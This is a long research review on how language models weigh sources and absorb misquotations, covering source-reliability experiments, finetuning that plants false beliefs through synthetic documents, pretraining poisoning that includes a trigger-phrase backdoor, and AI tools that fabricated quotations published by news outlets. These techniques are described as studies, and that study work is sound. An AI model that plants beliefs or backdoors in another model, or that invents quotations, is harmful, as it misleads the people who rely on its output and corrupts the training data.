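Misquotations on the web would do little harm if models gave careful sources more weight than careless ones. In the example of 1,000 pages about the insanity line, a model that strongly favoured Quote Investigator over inspirational essays would not name Einstein, even though 900 of the pages do. A model can read a page while composing an answer, with the publisher's name in its input, or learn from the page during training and answer months later from its weights. Researchers have tested how much the source matters in both cases, mostly with artificial claims and hardly ever with quotations.

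### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave a model one source that was always right and another always wrong. They took 4,000 of the most-read entries in a database of famous people and wrote six questions about each, such as when the person was born and what they did. They then replaced the names with random aliases, so a training example might ask what "xyz" did and give the answer "queen".

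Other training examples, called definitions, linked each alias to a person. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag were always right. If one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag were always wrong, so one might link an alias to Socrates when the answers about that alias didn't fit him. Because the tags were meaningless, the model could learn which one was reliable only by comparing definitions with answers elsewhere in the training data.

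The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the first stage, the researchers finetuned it on definitions and questions together. In the second stage, they finetuned it on only definitions, all of them correct, for new aliases and new people. This stage included no questions, so treating the tags differently did not help the model. The researchers then tested it on questions about the new aliases.

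The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from each source in the second. The researchers call the difference, averaged over 20 runs, small but significant. Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, the gap between the two tags was wider, but the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. They couldn't explain this, although the reliable tag did come out ahead when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can learn to discount a bad source than that they learn to favour a good one.

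Even this ability would give limited protection against misquotations. In one variation, the reliable tag was wrong 5 percent of the time and the unreliable tag was right 5 percent of the time. The model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though other training examples contradicted the false ones. A model could likewise absorb a respected publisher's occasional misquotation, such as the Wilde line on Penguin's site. Definitions from the source that was always wrong also influenced the model somewhat. The researchers think this was probably because the alias and the name appeared side by side, which is what O'Toole calls "textual proximity".

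A source also counted as reliable only because it agreed with the rest of the training data. On the web, a quotation site can agree with hundreds of others because they all copied the same mistake. The researchers warn that "conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings" could mislead models simply by being widespread. They also note that they used only toy datasets, and that the effect still needs to be reproduced with the kind of text real models train on.

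### Thousands of documents, whoever is speaking

The belief experiment by Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more realistic text. Its 24 false claims ranged from plausible news, such as the claim about the golfer Dustin Johnson, to technical falsehoods about Roman concrete, to the false law of gravity.

Researchers tested whether the model applied the claim about cakes baking at 450°F by asking it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, requesting a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and having it find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true. In a separate test, they planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers, and told it to examine its knowledge critically. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer.

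To find out how much repetition a belief requires, the researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, training on a smaller set many times worked about as well as training on a large set once. It worked less well for the least plausible claims. For one of these, about a comment in computer code, using only 2,000 different documents cut the rate of belief from 80 to 50 percent.

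Paraphrases of a single text were enough to make the model give the false answer to a direct question, but it was much more likely to use the claim in other tasks if it had learned it from many kinds of document. A misquotation found only on quotation sites is closer to the paraphrase case, while one that also appears in speeches, textbooks and business advice might affect a model's wider picture of the person. This is an extrapolation, since none of the 24 claims was a quotation.

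A claim's initial plausibility to the model also made a large difference. The researchers measured this as the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and it explained about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. After learning the false law of gravity, for example, the model used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Most misattributions are plausible enough that a model that had learned them would not identify them as false in this way.

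Slocum and colleagues then tested whether it mattered who made the claim in the documents. They had a model rewrite the finished documents to name well-known, credible people and institutions, to name believable but fictional ones, or to remove all affiliations and other signs of credibility. The three versions planted the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Making the documents consistent with one another and stating the claim clearly in them mattered much more.

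The model could still learn the speakers' names along with the claims. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, and the documents credited this discovery to an invented researcher, Dr. Elena Marconi. When the researchers asked the trained model to improve a trading program, it cited Marconi's 2018 research. The model trained on well-known names may similarly have learned to credit real people with research they never did, but Slocum and colleagues don't report testing for this.

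The result on speakers seems to conflict with the one on tags, but the experiments used different kinds of training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples in which one tag was right and the other wrong. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in documents that all supported the same claim, so the documents never included a disagreement between a credible speaker and an unknown one. They also used so many documents that a small effect of credibility could have been hard to detect. A test with about 2,000 documents, where belief is only starting to form, would have been more sensitive.

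### When the source is in the input

Models rely more on sources when they read conflicting documents in their input. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models of 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities by changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. Because everything was fictional, training couldn't have taught the models which version was right.

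The sources were fictional too. They were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users with names like "@GrantedMortal7505". For each pair, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability that the model gave to answer A, first without naming any sources and then with a source for each table. The difference is the model's source preference:

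SP = *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources).

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 60 percent when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports answer B, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because the order of the answers often affects a model's choice.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven of them preferred both government and newspapers to both named individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. The models also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

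Repetition could reverse this ranking. The researchers set a government table against a social media claim and strengthened the claim in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy of the table, listing two users | 6.2 |

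Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured the social media claim over the government's. When it appeared once but listed two users, they still favoured the government's claim. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, because a second witness adds evidence that a second copy from the same person doesn't. This is worrying for questions about quotations, because a search for a popular misquotation can easily return several pages that copied the same list.

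Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. They then trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to answer as the original would if nothing were repeated. Training reduced the quantity

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(no repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(repetition),

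where *D* measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those that the original model gives without repetition. The *D*(no repetition) term keeps the copy's existing source preferences, and the *D*(repetition) term penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The researchers trained the copy on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users with an added instruction to consider credibility. When the choice was between a government table and an unsourced one, the training reduced the effect of repetition on the model's preference by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government table, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the choice was between a government table and a social media user's, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and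 the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1. In the original model, repeating a social media table had almost ten times as much effect as the difference between a government agency and a social media user.

The fix shows that a model can learn to ignore repetition, but only in a very simple setting. The models answered multiple-choice questions about tables, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers point out that a program could have solved the problem by deleting the duplicate table. Deleting duplicates is harder on the web, where copies differ in wording and two similar pages may be independent reports.

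### Real publications and unreliable advice

Models can easily tell a government agency from an anonymous account, but they are much worse at telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with numerical answers, then told each model the answer a named news site gave and asked again. The 132 real sites varied in popularity and reliability, according to a score that combines several existing ratings.

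A model that weighed its sources well would change its answer more for a reliable site. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at this. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though neither had much. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that made their answers more accurate, but no better at distinguishing between sources. Simple instructions helped, such as telling the model to rate the site's reliability first.

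These results are compatible with those of Schuster and colleagues, because a name like "Civil Registry" shows what kind of source it is, whereas judging a news site is harder and requires knowing its record. Questions about misquotations usually require the harder judgement, since the conflict is often between a famous publisher or a huge quotation site and a specialist site that has checked the archives. Both studies also found that models favour popular sources, a preference that would lead them to the wrong side in such conflicts.

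Telling a model that a source is unreliable doesn't fully stop the source from influencing it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers gave models a reliable and an unreliable text to summarise and told them to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable text came from Reuters and the other from an unknown source, another model judged that the unreliable text had still influenced 43 percent of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29 percent by GPT-4o and 24 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

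*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports an even clearer failure to weigh a source by its accuracy. The researchers gave two models four-option multiple-choice questions, along with the answer chosen by a "predictor" and the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than chance, so a model should ignore it. If the predictor is never right, the model should rule out its answer. But both models moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases, and they moved more when its accuracy was 1 percent than when it was 5 percent.

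Repetition doesn't always add much, because one document can be enough to mislead a model. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an experiment that planted misleading documents among the material available to AI systems that search for sources and write reports. Without planted documents, the systems never reached the false conclusions. With one, they reached them 54.7 percent of the time on average, and with three, 61.0 percent. Four or five documents had no further effect. Schuster and colleagues may have found a much larger effect of repetition because they always presented two conflicting claims, so a second copy of one could change which claim the model favored. Repetition has less room to matter when a model finds no page that contradicts a claim, as with the journalist Thomas Germain's hot dog contest.

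### The same material, read and learned

The source therefore has some influence when a model reads, though less than it should, and little or none when it learns. But these studies used different models and claims, so they can only be compared loosely. Three of the research teams provide better evidence because they tested both reading and learning with the same or similar material.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which each question came with its definition in the same input. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, including for aliases it had never seen. The same kind of tag had only a small effect when the definitions were separate training examples.

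The researchers also looked for traces of the tags inside the model trained on separate definitions. Simple classifiers couldn't identify a definition's tag from the model's internal activity while it answered a question, at least with the standard word order. So the tag probably affected how much the model learned from the definition, rather than being recalled later to judge whether the definition was reliable.

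Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every planted document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were untrue. The model easily recognised such a document as false when asked to judge it. But after training on thousands of them, it believed the plausible claims about as strongly as when the documents had no notice. The notices weakened belief only in the most implausible claims.

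The planted documents carried a warning at the top and then asserted the claim throughout, whereas an article on Quote Investigator argues against the false attribution from beginning to end. The experiment therefore doesn't show that debunking articles teach models the errors they correct. The Goodreads dataset is a closer parallel, because it lists Wilde as the author of a line and marks the line as misattributed only in a tag. The experiment suggests that a model could learn to credit Wilde with the line even if developers kept the tag in the training text.

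The November 2026 study by Sutradhar and Roger compared putting a false claim in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with finetuning the model on the claim. They finetuned 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about one claim. When the unmodified model went along with a claim in its prompt, it almost always said the claim came from the prompt. The finetuned copies usually stated the claim as their own knowledge and backed down less often when challenged.

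The researchers saw a similar difference inside the models. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model's internal activity points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were much more prominent when the unmodified model processed a false claim in its prompt than when the prompt contained no claim. In a finetuned copy, they were prominent for other false claims but not for the one it had learned. The researchers tested only small models, but their results fit those of Slocum and colleagues. A chatbot that takes a false quotation from a page it has just read may name the page, so the user can check it. The user is less likely to get a source or any sign of doubt if the model learned the quotation in training.

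The way models are trained helps explain the difference. When the claim, its source and the question are all in the input, the model can use the source to work out its answer. In training, correctly predicting text from a careless website reduces the model's penalty as much as correctly predicting text from an encyclopedia. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) argues that this process "typically lacks awareness of data sources" and may leave a model giving the most frequent answer in its corpus. A website's name can help a model predict the text of that site's pages, but a user who asks who said something rarely names a website.

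### From finetuning to pretraining

Most of the evidence on learning comes from finetuning, which differs from pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from its corpus, most obviously in how concentrated the text is. Slocum and colleagues' documents contained about 20 million tokens on a single claim, which would be only about one token in 300,000 in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Web pages also tend to mention a misquotation in a single sentence, while the planted documents discussed their claim at length.

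Finetuning also comes last, so a false claim has to displace what the model has already learned, but no later text corrects it. In pretraining, true and false versions are mixed together, among text on every other subject. Finetuning experiments probably overstate how easily a stray misquotation becomes a belief, because their data is concentrated on the false claim. The need to displace existing knowledge has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured how far the two cancel out.

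Finetuning on one subject also has side effects. Without precautions, Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the planted claim in answers to loosely related questions. One model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned it when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each planted document with a special marker reduced this but did not eliminate it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the training material in the internal activity of models finetuned in this way. Measures to remove those signs also affected how strongly the models held the false claims. A model that had picked up a misquotation from scattered web pages would presumably not show these side effects.

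*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) used more natural text. The researchers trained models on real misinformation from Facebook and compared them with models trained on matching truthful text, which matters because any further training can change a model's answers. The false posts influenced the models' answers about their subject, even though models rank social media low as a source when they read. But the researchers didn't test whether the same claims would have had more influence if they had come from a newspaper.

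Experiments on pretraining suggest that repetition matters, though none of them compares its effect with that of the source. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through its training and found that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. The link appeared early and grew stronger. The facts were true, so the study doesn't show what happens when a false version is more common.

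In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers added slanted documents to the pretraining text. Even after chatbot training, the models still favoured the side that the documents promoted. This answers the objection that models might not repeat the web's errors because chatbot training might remove the false beliefs they absorbed. Another of the researchers' attacks worked when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were malicious, but it made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, so it doesn't show how little text it takes to change a belief.

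No published pretraining experiment appears to vary the frequency of a false claim and the reliability of its source independently. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continue a model's pretraining on true and false versions of the same claims and vary the false share from 10 to 100 percent. A suitable experiment would also need to vary the kind of source that states each version and dilute the claims in ordinary text.

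The closest test from 2026 is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which reports on small models trained from scratch on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models favored whichever kind of solution was more common. They preferred the correct answer in 47 percent of test pairs when half the solutions were correct, in 28 percent when 40 percent were, and in 10 percent when 20 percent were.

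Random errors did much less damage. With only 20 percent of the solutions correct, the model still preferred the correct answer in 64 percent of pairs, though this figure comes from a single training run. Random errors are spread over many different wrong answers, so each one is rare, and the result isn't evidence that the model favours truth. The same would apply to names. If 60 percent of pages misattribute a line to Einstein and the rest name the real author, Einstein is the more common name. If the 60 percent are divided equally among Einstein, Twain and Franklin, each has 20 percent, and the real author, with 40 percent, is the most common.

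## Whether machine-made quotations are feeding back into the web

A later model could repeat a quotation that a chatbot invents today. Somebody would have to publish the quotation, a crawler would have to copy the page, and developers would have to keep the page when they filter the crawl. The model would then have to learn the quotation well enough to repeat it. Kalai and colleagues showed that models can produce falsehoods even from error-free training text, so this loop can start without a false web page.

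People have certainly published quotations that models invented, and there is good evidence that machine-written text ends up in training data. But no published study appears to show a model repeating a particular machine-made quotation that it learned in training.

### Invented quotations in print

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a May 2026 book about AI's effect on truth, quotes the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that the most sophisticated language model "is like a mirror" that reflects our own morality. In The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, Swisher says she "never said that". The newspaper found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it reviewed. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

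Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations in his book failed scrutiny, although it had been through five rounds of editing. He writes that dead links and unsourced quotations were easy to catch, but some errors that read well survived. He also thinks the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. A new edition quotes Swisher correctly.

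The quotations were false in different ways. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two lines credited to one of her books weren't in it and were also wrong. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words credited to her book in a radio interview instead. A quotation attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre joined a real phrase to one he didn't recall using, though he thought the idea fitted his work.

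The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article in February 2026 because it misquoted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. The article credited the quotations to his blog, where they don't appear. An AI tool generated them, according to the editor's note reprinted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. One of the article's two reporters said he had mistakenly used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica later fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

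In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses instead that the tool made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs from copying it. The reporter's explanation implies that the tool garbled the quotations rather than fabricating them.

Two other cases involved AI summaries. In April 2026 The New York Times attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, that was actually an AI tool's summary of his views. The tool had presented the summary as a quotation, according to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reprints. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, said he had worked from AI summaries of reports and wrongly attributed words to people. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that 15 of his 53 newsletter posts contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations.

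In all these cases, the writer or the publication confirmed that AI was involved. That is harder to establish when a website's operators don't answer questions. In September 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, listed false quotations attributed to its staff in several online outlets. The editor of one of them, WinBuzzer, admitted that AI was the cause. In June 2026 EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director. EFF doesn't say for certain that a model invented these people. The quotations misrepresent a real organisation even though the speakers are imaginary.

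Futurism found a similar site, The Enlightened Mindset, with thousands of articles dating back only to January 2023. Most had signs of machine writing, such as generic text and garbled pictures. One, on whether a robot played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films, quoted Reuben Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge". Binns is a real researcher, but he works at Oxford and never said the words. He did tell Futurism that he more or less agreed with them. The site misquoted other academics too, sometimes crediting them with books that don't exist.

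These cases show that people publish machine-made quotations, including in respected outlets, but not how often. A false quotation is usually discovered only when somebody checks it, and reporters and readers are more likely to check a well-known newspaper than a Harry Potter fan site. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI errors in the press in *AI in journalism*, but we can't calculate a rate from known cases alone.

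### Counting invented references

Fabricated academic references are easier to count than fabricated quotations, because a program can check whether a cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers were from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10 percent sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

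The researchers searched for each title in two large databases of academic work and found matches for 95.1 percent of the references. They then used a language model to set aside references to non-academic sources and to clean up badly extracted titles, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match, so the researchers counted as invented only the rise in the unmatched rate above its level before ChatGPT.

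| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91 |
| arXiv | 0.39 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21 |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones.

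The method assumes that ordinary matching errors would have stayed at their old rate without language models. If authors started citing more works that the databases don't cover, the estimate would be too high. But the excess was larger in fields and individual papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which suggests that language models caused much of it. The count also leaves out real papers listed with the wrong authors.

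Checks by moderators and journals removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When the researchers compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions, they found 85.3 percent of the invented references still in the published versions.

An invented reference that names a real scientist is a misattribution, because it credits that person with work they didn't do. The names in these references were less likely than usual to belong to a published researcher. Those that did belonged to people with, on average, 68.8 percent more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

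The study shows that publishers miss most invented references, even though references are easy to look up. Quotations are usually harder to check, since the speaker may have said them in an interview or a speech that nobody transcribed. But the study doesn't measure false quotations, and the rates may be quite different in journalism.

### From published page to training corpus

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of the web pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained text that a model had written or edited. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls going back to 2019. Programs that detect machine writing make many mistakes, so the researchers used pages from before 2022, when very little web text was machine-written, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and test collections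 of known origin to estimate how much machine text they miss.

The share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was highest, at 27.5 percent, on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. On the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, it was 11.6 percent.

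Developers filter these pages before training, which may reduce the loop's effect, but machine-written text still gets through. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two filtered corpora that include pages from after ChatGPT's release. In both, the estimated probability that a text was machine-written was flat until the release in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

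This is good evidence that models now train on other models' writing, but much of that writing may be accurate. The figures also leave out some of the pages that matter most here. According to the reporter, people wrote the Ars Technica article, and only the quotations came from ChatGPT. A detector applied to the whole page would probably classify it as human-written.

A crawler may copy a false quotation before the publisher removes it. The New York Times published an article containing a fabricated Pierre Poilievre quotation on 14 April and corrected it on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A reader had questioned the quotation on the second day, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. Any crawler that copied the article during those 17 days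 would have kept the false version.

Invented quotations can also persist on other pages. A WinBuzzer journalist reused one attributed to EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, in two later stories. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent works that papers cite. Some authors may have copied these citations from earlier papers, but a model could also have given several people the same invented title.

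### From one model to another

A model can pick up another model's misattribution through search, without being trained on it. In September 2023, as part of a test, Daniel Griffin posted links to chatbots' false answers about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* reports that Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard then repeated the claims as fact and credited Shannon with a paper he never wrote. They didn't mention that their source was another chatbot.

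Lily Ray, a search marketing consultant, suggests in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* that this happens on a larger scale. In what she calls a working theory, automated sites copy an invented detail from one machine-written article, and AI search tools then treat the copies as confirmation. The theory is plausible, given how strongly repetition affected the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, but her evidence is a set of examples from her own field.

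*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested part of the process in a simulation. Four models wrote short articles over five rounds, using a mix of true and false accounts of the same 12 facts. From the third round on, one group of writers also received the previous round's articles, while a comparison group received more outside material instead. In the final round, 92 of the first group's 96 articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the comparison group.

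However, fewer articles endorsed the claim in the recirculation group (14) than in the comparison group (22). The models had begun to report it as something other people said. A later reader or model would still encounter the whole claim, but with some sign of doubt.

Recirculation had a small effect on the number of false claims, and one model, Kimi K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles. For one disputed quotation, recirculation reduced the number of articles that repeated the false version without rejecting it. Every writer received material in which false accounts outnumbered true ones three to one, so false claims were bound to be common in both groups. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment did not test the effect of training.

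Studies of training give only indirect evidence that later models learn invented quotations from the web. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" didn't come from a language model, and Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of machine-written documents to plant each claim in a model. An invented quotation on a handful of pages has much less influence.

### Why the last link is hard to show

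Most companies don't publish their training data, and the open corpora are often too old to include recent quotations. Olmo 3 came out in 2025, so its corpus can't contain the false quotations from 2026. If a chatbot did repeat one of them, it might have found it by searching the web.

A later model could also invent the same words independently. Two WinBuzzer articles included the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card" in false quotations, one credited to McSherry and the other to a different EFF employee, Eva Galperin. The journalist could have copied the phrase, but a model may tend to produce it whenever it writes in the voice of an EFF expert. A short match between a published quotation and a later model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the words from the page.

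Researchers could test whether models learn machine-made quotations from the web by choosing long, distinctive ones that are known to be machine-made and have a clear publication date. They would ask models trained before and after that date about each quotation, with search turned off and the questions worded in many ways. The older models' answers would show how often the words arise by chance. If only the newer models attributed the quotation to the person the page falsely credited, and the page was found in their training data, that would be good evidence that they had learned it from the web. The Binns quotation dates from January 2023, so researchers could already look for it in open corpora.

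### Corrections and older errors

Some machine-made quotations are corrected more often than they are repeated as real. The false Swisher quotation first appeared in a book, and a newspaper article later reported on it. FlowingData, a site about statistics and data graphics, reprinted the quotation in full with Swisher's denial. A model trained mainly on such pages would have a good chance of learning that the quotation is false, though it would also see Swisher's name beside the words many times.

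Most of the false EFF quotations got far less attention. Two of the outlets didn't answer EFF's complaints, and EFF's article may be the only page that corrects the quotations. Quotations that nobody has noticed are probably the most likely to mislead a later model.

Human misquotation is also much older and more plentiful than the machine-made kind. The worst journalism has long credited people with views they don't hold, according to CJR's column, and the insanity line was credited to Einstein decades before ChatGPT. For a saying like that, a few machine-written pages make almost no difference. If 900 of 1,000 pages credit Einstein, ten new pages that credit Twain would lower Einstein's share only from 90 to 89.1 percent.

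Ten web pages repeating the same invented remark could be the only ones that quote an academic like Binns on the subject. If later models do learn false information about people from machine-made quotations, this should happen first with people who are rarely quoted, like him.

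## Remedies in the training data

Developers could correct or remove false attributions before a model is trained on them, whether a person or a chatbot made the mistake. This would help most if errors in web text are the main cause of misattribution. It would do little about misattributions that a model invents or errors that a chatbot picks up while searching the web.

### What quality filters reward

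Many developers use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each web page, and discard those with low scores. To build the public corpus FineWeb-Edu, its developers had a large model, Llama 3 70B, rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate the ratings. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the original corpus had 15 trillion tokens, and keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion.

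*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a simpler classifier. Its examples of good text were answers written to train chatbots and posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. The classifier scores text using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so replacing "Einstein" with another name in an essay about insanity would barely change the essay's score.

Writing style measurably affects classifier scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two other classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, the rewriting lifted about 5 to 7 percent of pages over the usual threshold. The same preference would raise the score of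 an encyclopedic article that contains a false quotation.

*Gaperon* (2025), which presents English-French models, came closer to checking facts. It used a model to rate pages for accuracy, along with clarity, grammar and other qualities, and trained a classifier on the ratings. But the accuracy ratings are limited by what the rating model knows. If that model has wrongly learned that Einstein defined insanity, it is unlikely to mark down an essay for repeating the claim.

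Quality filters may even remove evidence of who said what. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier trained like the one in *DataComp-LM* rejected many well-written, informative texts. The classifier may have learned to treat news formatting as a sign of low quality. Newspapers are often the first to print a quotation, as with the Al-Anon report in Knoxville, so rejecting their articles could leave a corpus with the popular version of a line but not the original.

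### Copies and near copies

Removing duplicates should help in principle, because repetition strongly affects what models learn. But the most common method, MinHash, compares whole pages. In *FineWeb2* (2025), the developers break each page into overlapping runs of five words and compute 112 short codes from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight codes match in at least one group. If *s* is the number of runs that both pages contain, divided by the number that appear in either, the chance of catching the pair is

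1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

For two pages with *s* = 0.75, this is 77 percent. Two 500-word essays that have only the 14-word insanity line in common share ten runs out of 982, so *s* is about 0.01 and the chance of catching them is practically zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further stage that compares the suspected duplicates token by token, but its purpose is to avoid deleting pages that MinHash flagged by mistake.

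Searching for repeated passages instead of repeated pages catches more duplicates but misses copies with small changes. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training text of four small models, then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect on memorisation as the altered ones. A copy with 10 percent of its tokens replaced counted for at least 0.6 of an exact copy in the two models for which they give figures. With half the tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

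In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed from it in about 10 percent of their tokens. If a misquotation followed this pattern and each altered copy counted for 0.6 of an exact copy, the altered copies together would count for 1,800 exact copies.

| | Exact copies | Altered copies | Equivalent in exact copies |
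|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing exact copies | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 + 0.6 × 3,000 = 2,800 |
| After removing all but one | 1 | 3,000 | 1 + 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,801 |

Deleting 999 of the 1,000 exact copies reduces the misquotation's effect by only 36 percent. This figure is a rough illustration, since most quotations are much shorter than 100 tokens and the effects of thousands of copies may not simply add up. Shilov and colleagues measured how well models memorized wording, not whether they memorized who said it.

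An older result suggests that removing duplicates from the training data would help least with the most popular misquotations. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without duplicate removal. For passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, removing exact duplicates cut the share that the model memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It didn't help with passages that appeared more than about 100 times, possibly because too many near copies remained.

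Developers can also look for texts with similar meanings. *CuraWeb* (2026) does this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, but warns that strict rules for deleting similar pages remove valuable material on rare subjects. Comparing embeddings might also lead developers to delete an article debunking the claim that Einstein said the insanity line as a duplicate of an essay that credits him with it, since both are about the same thing.

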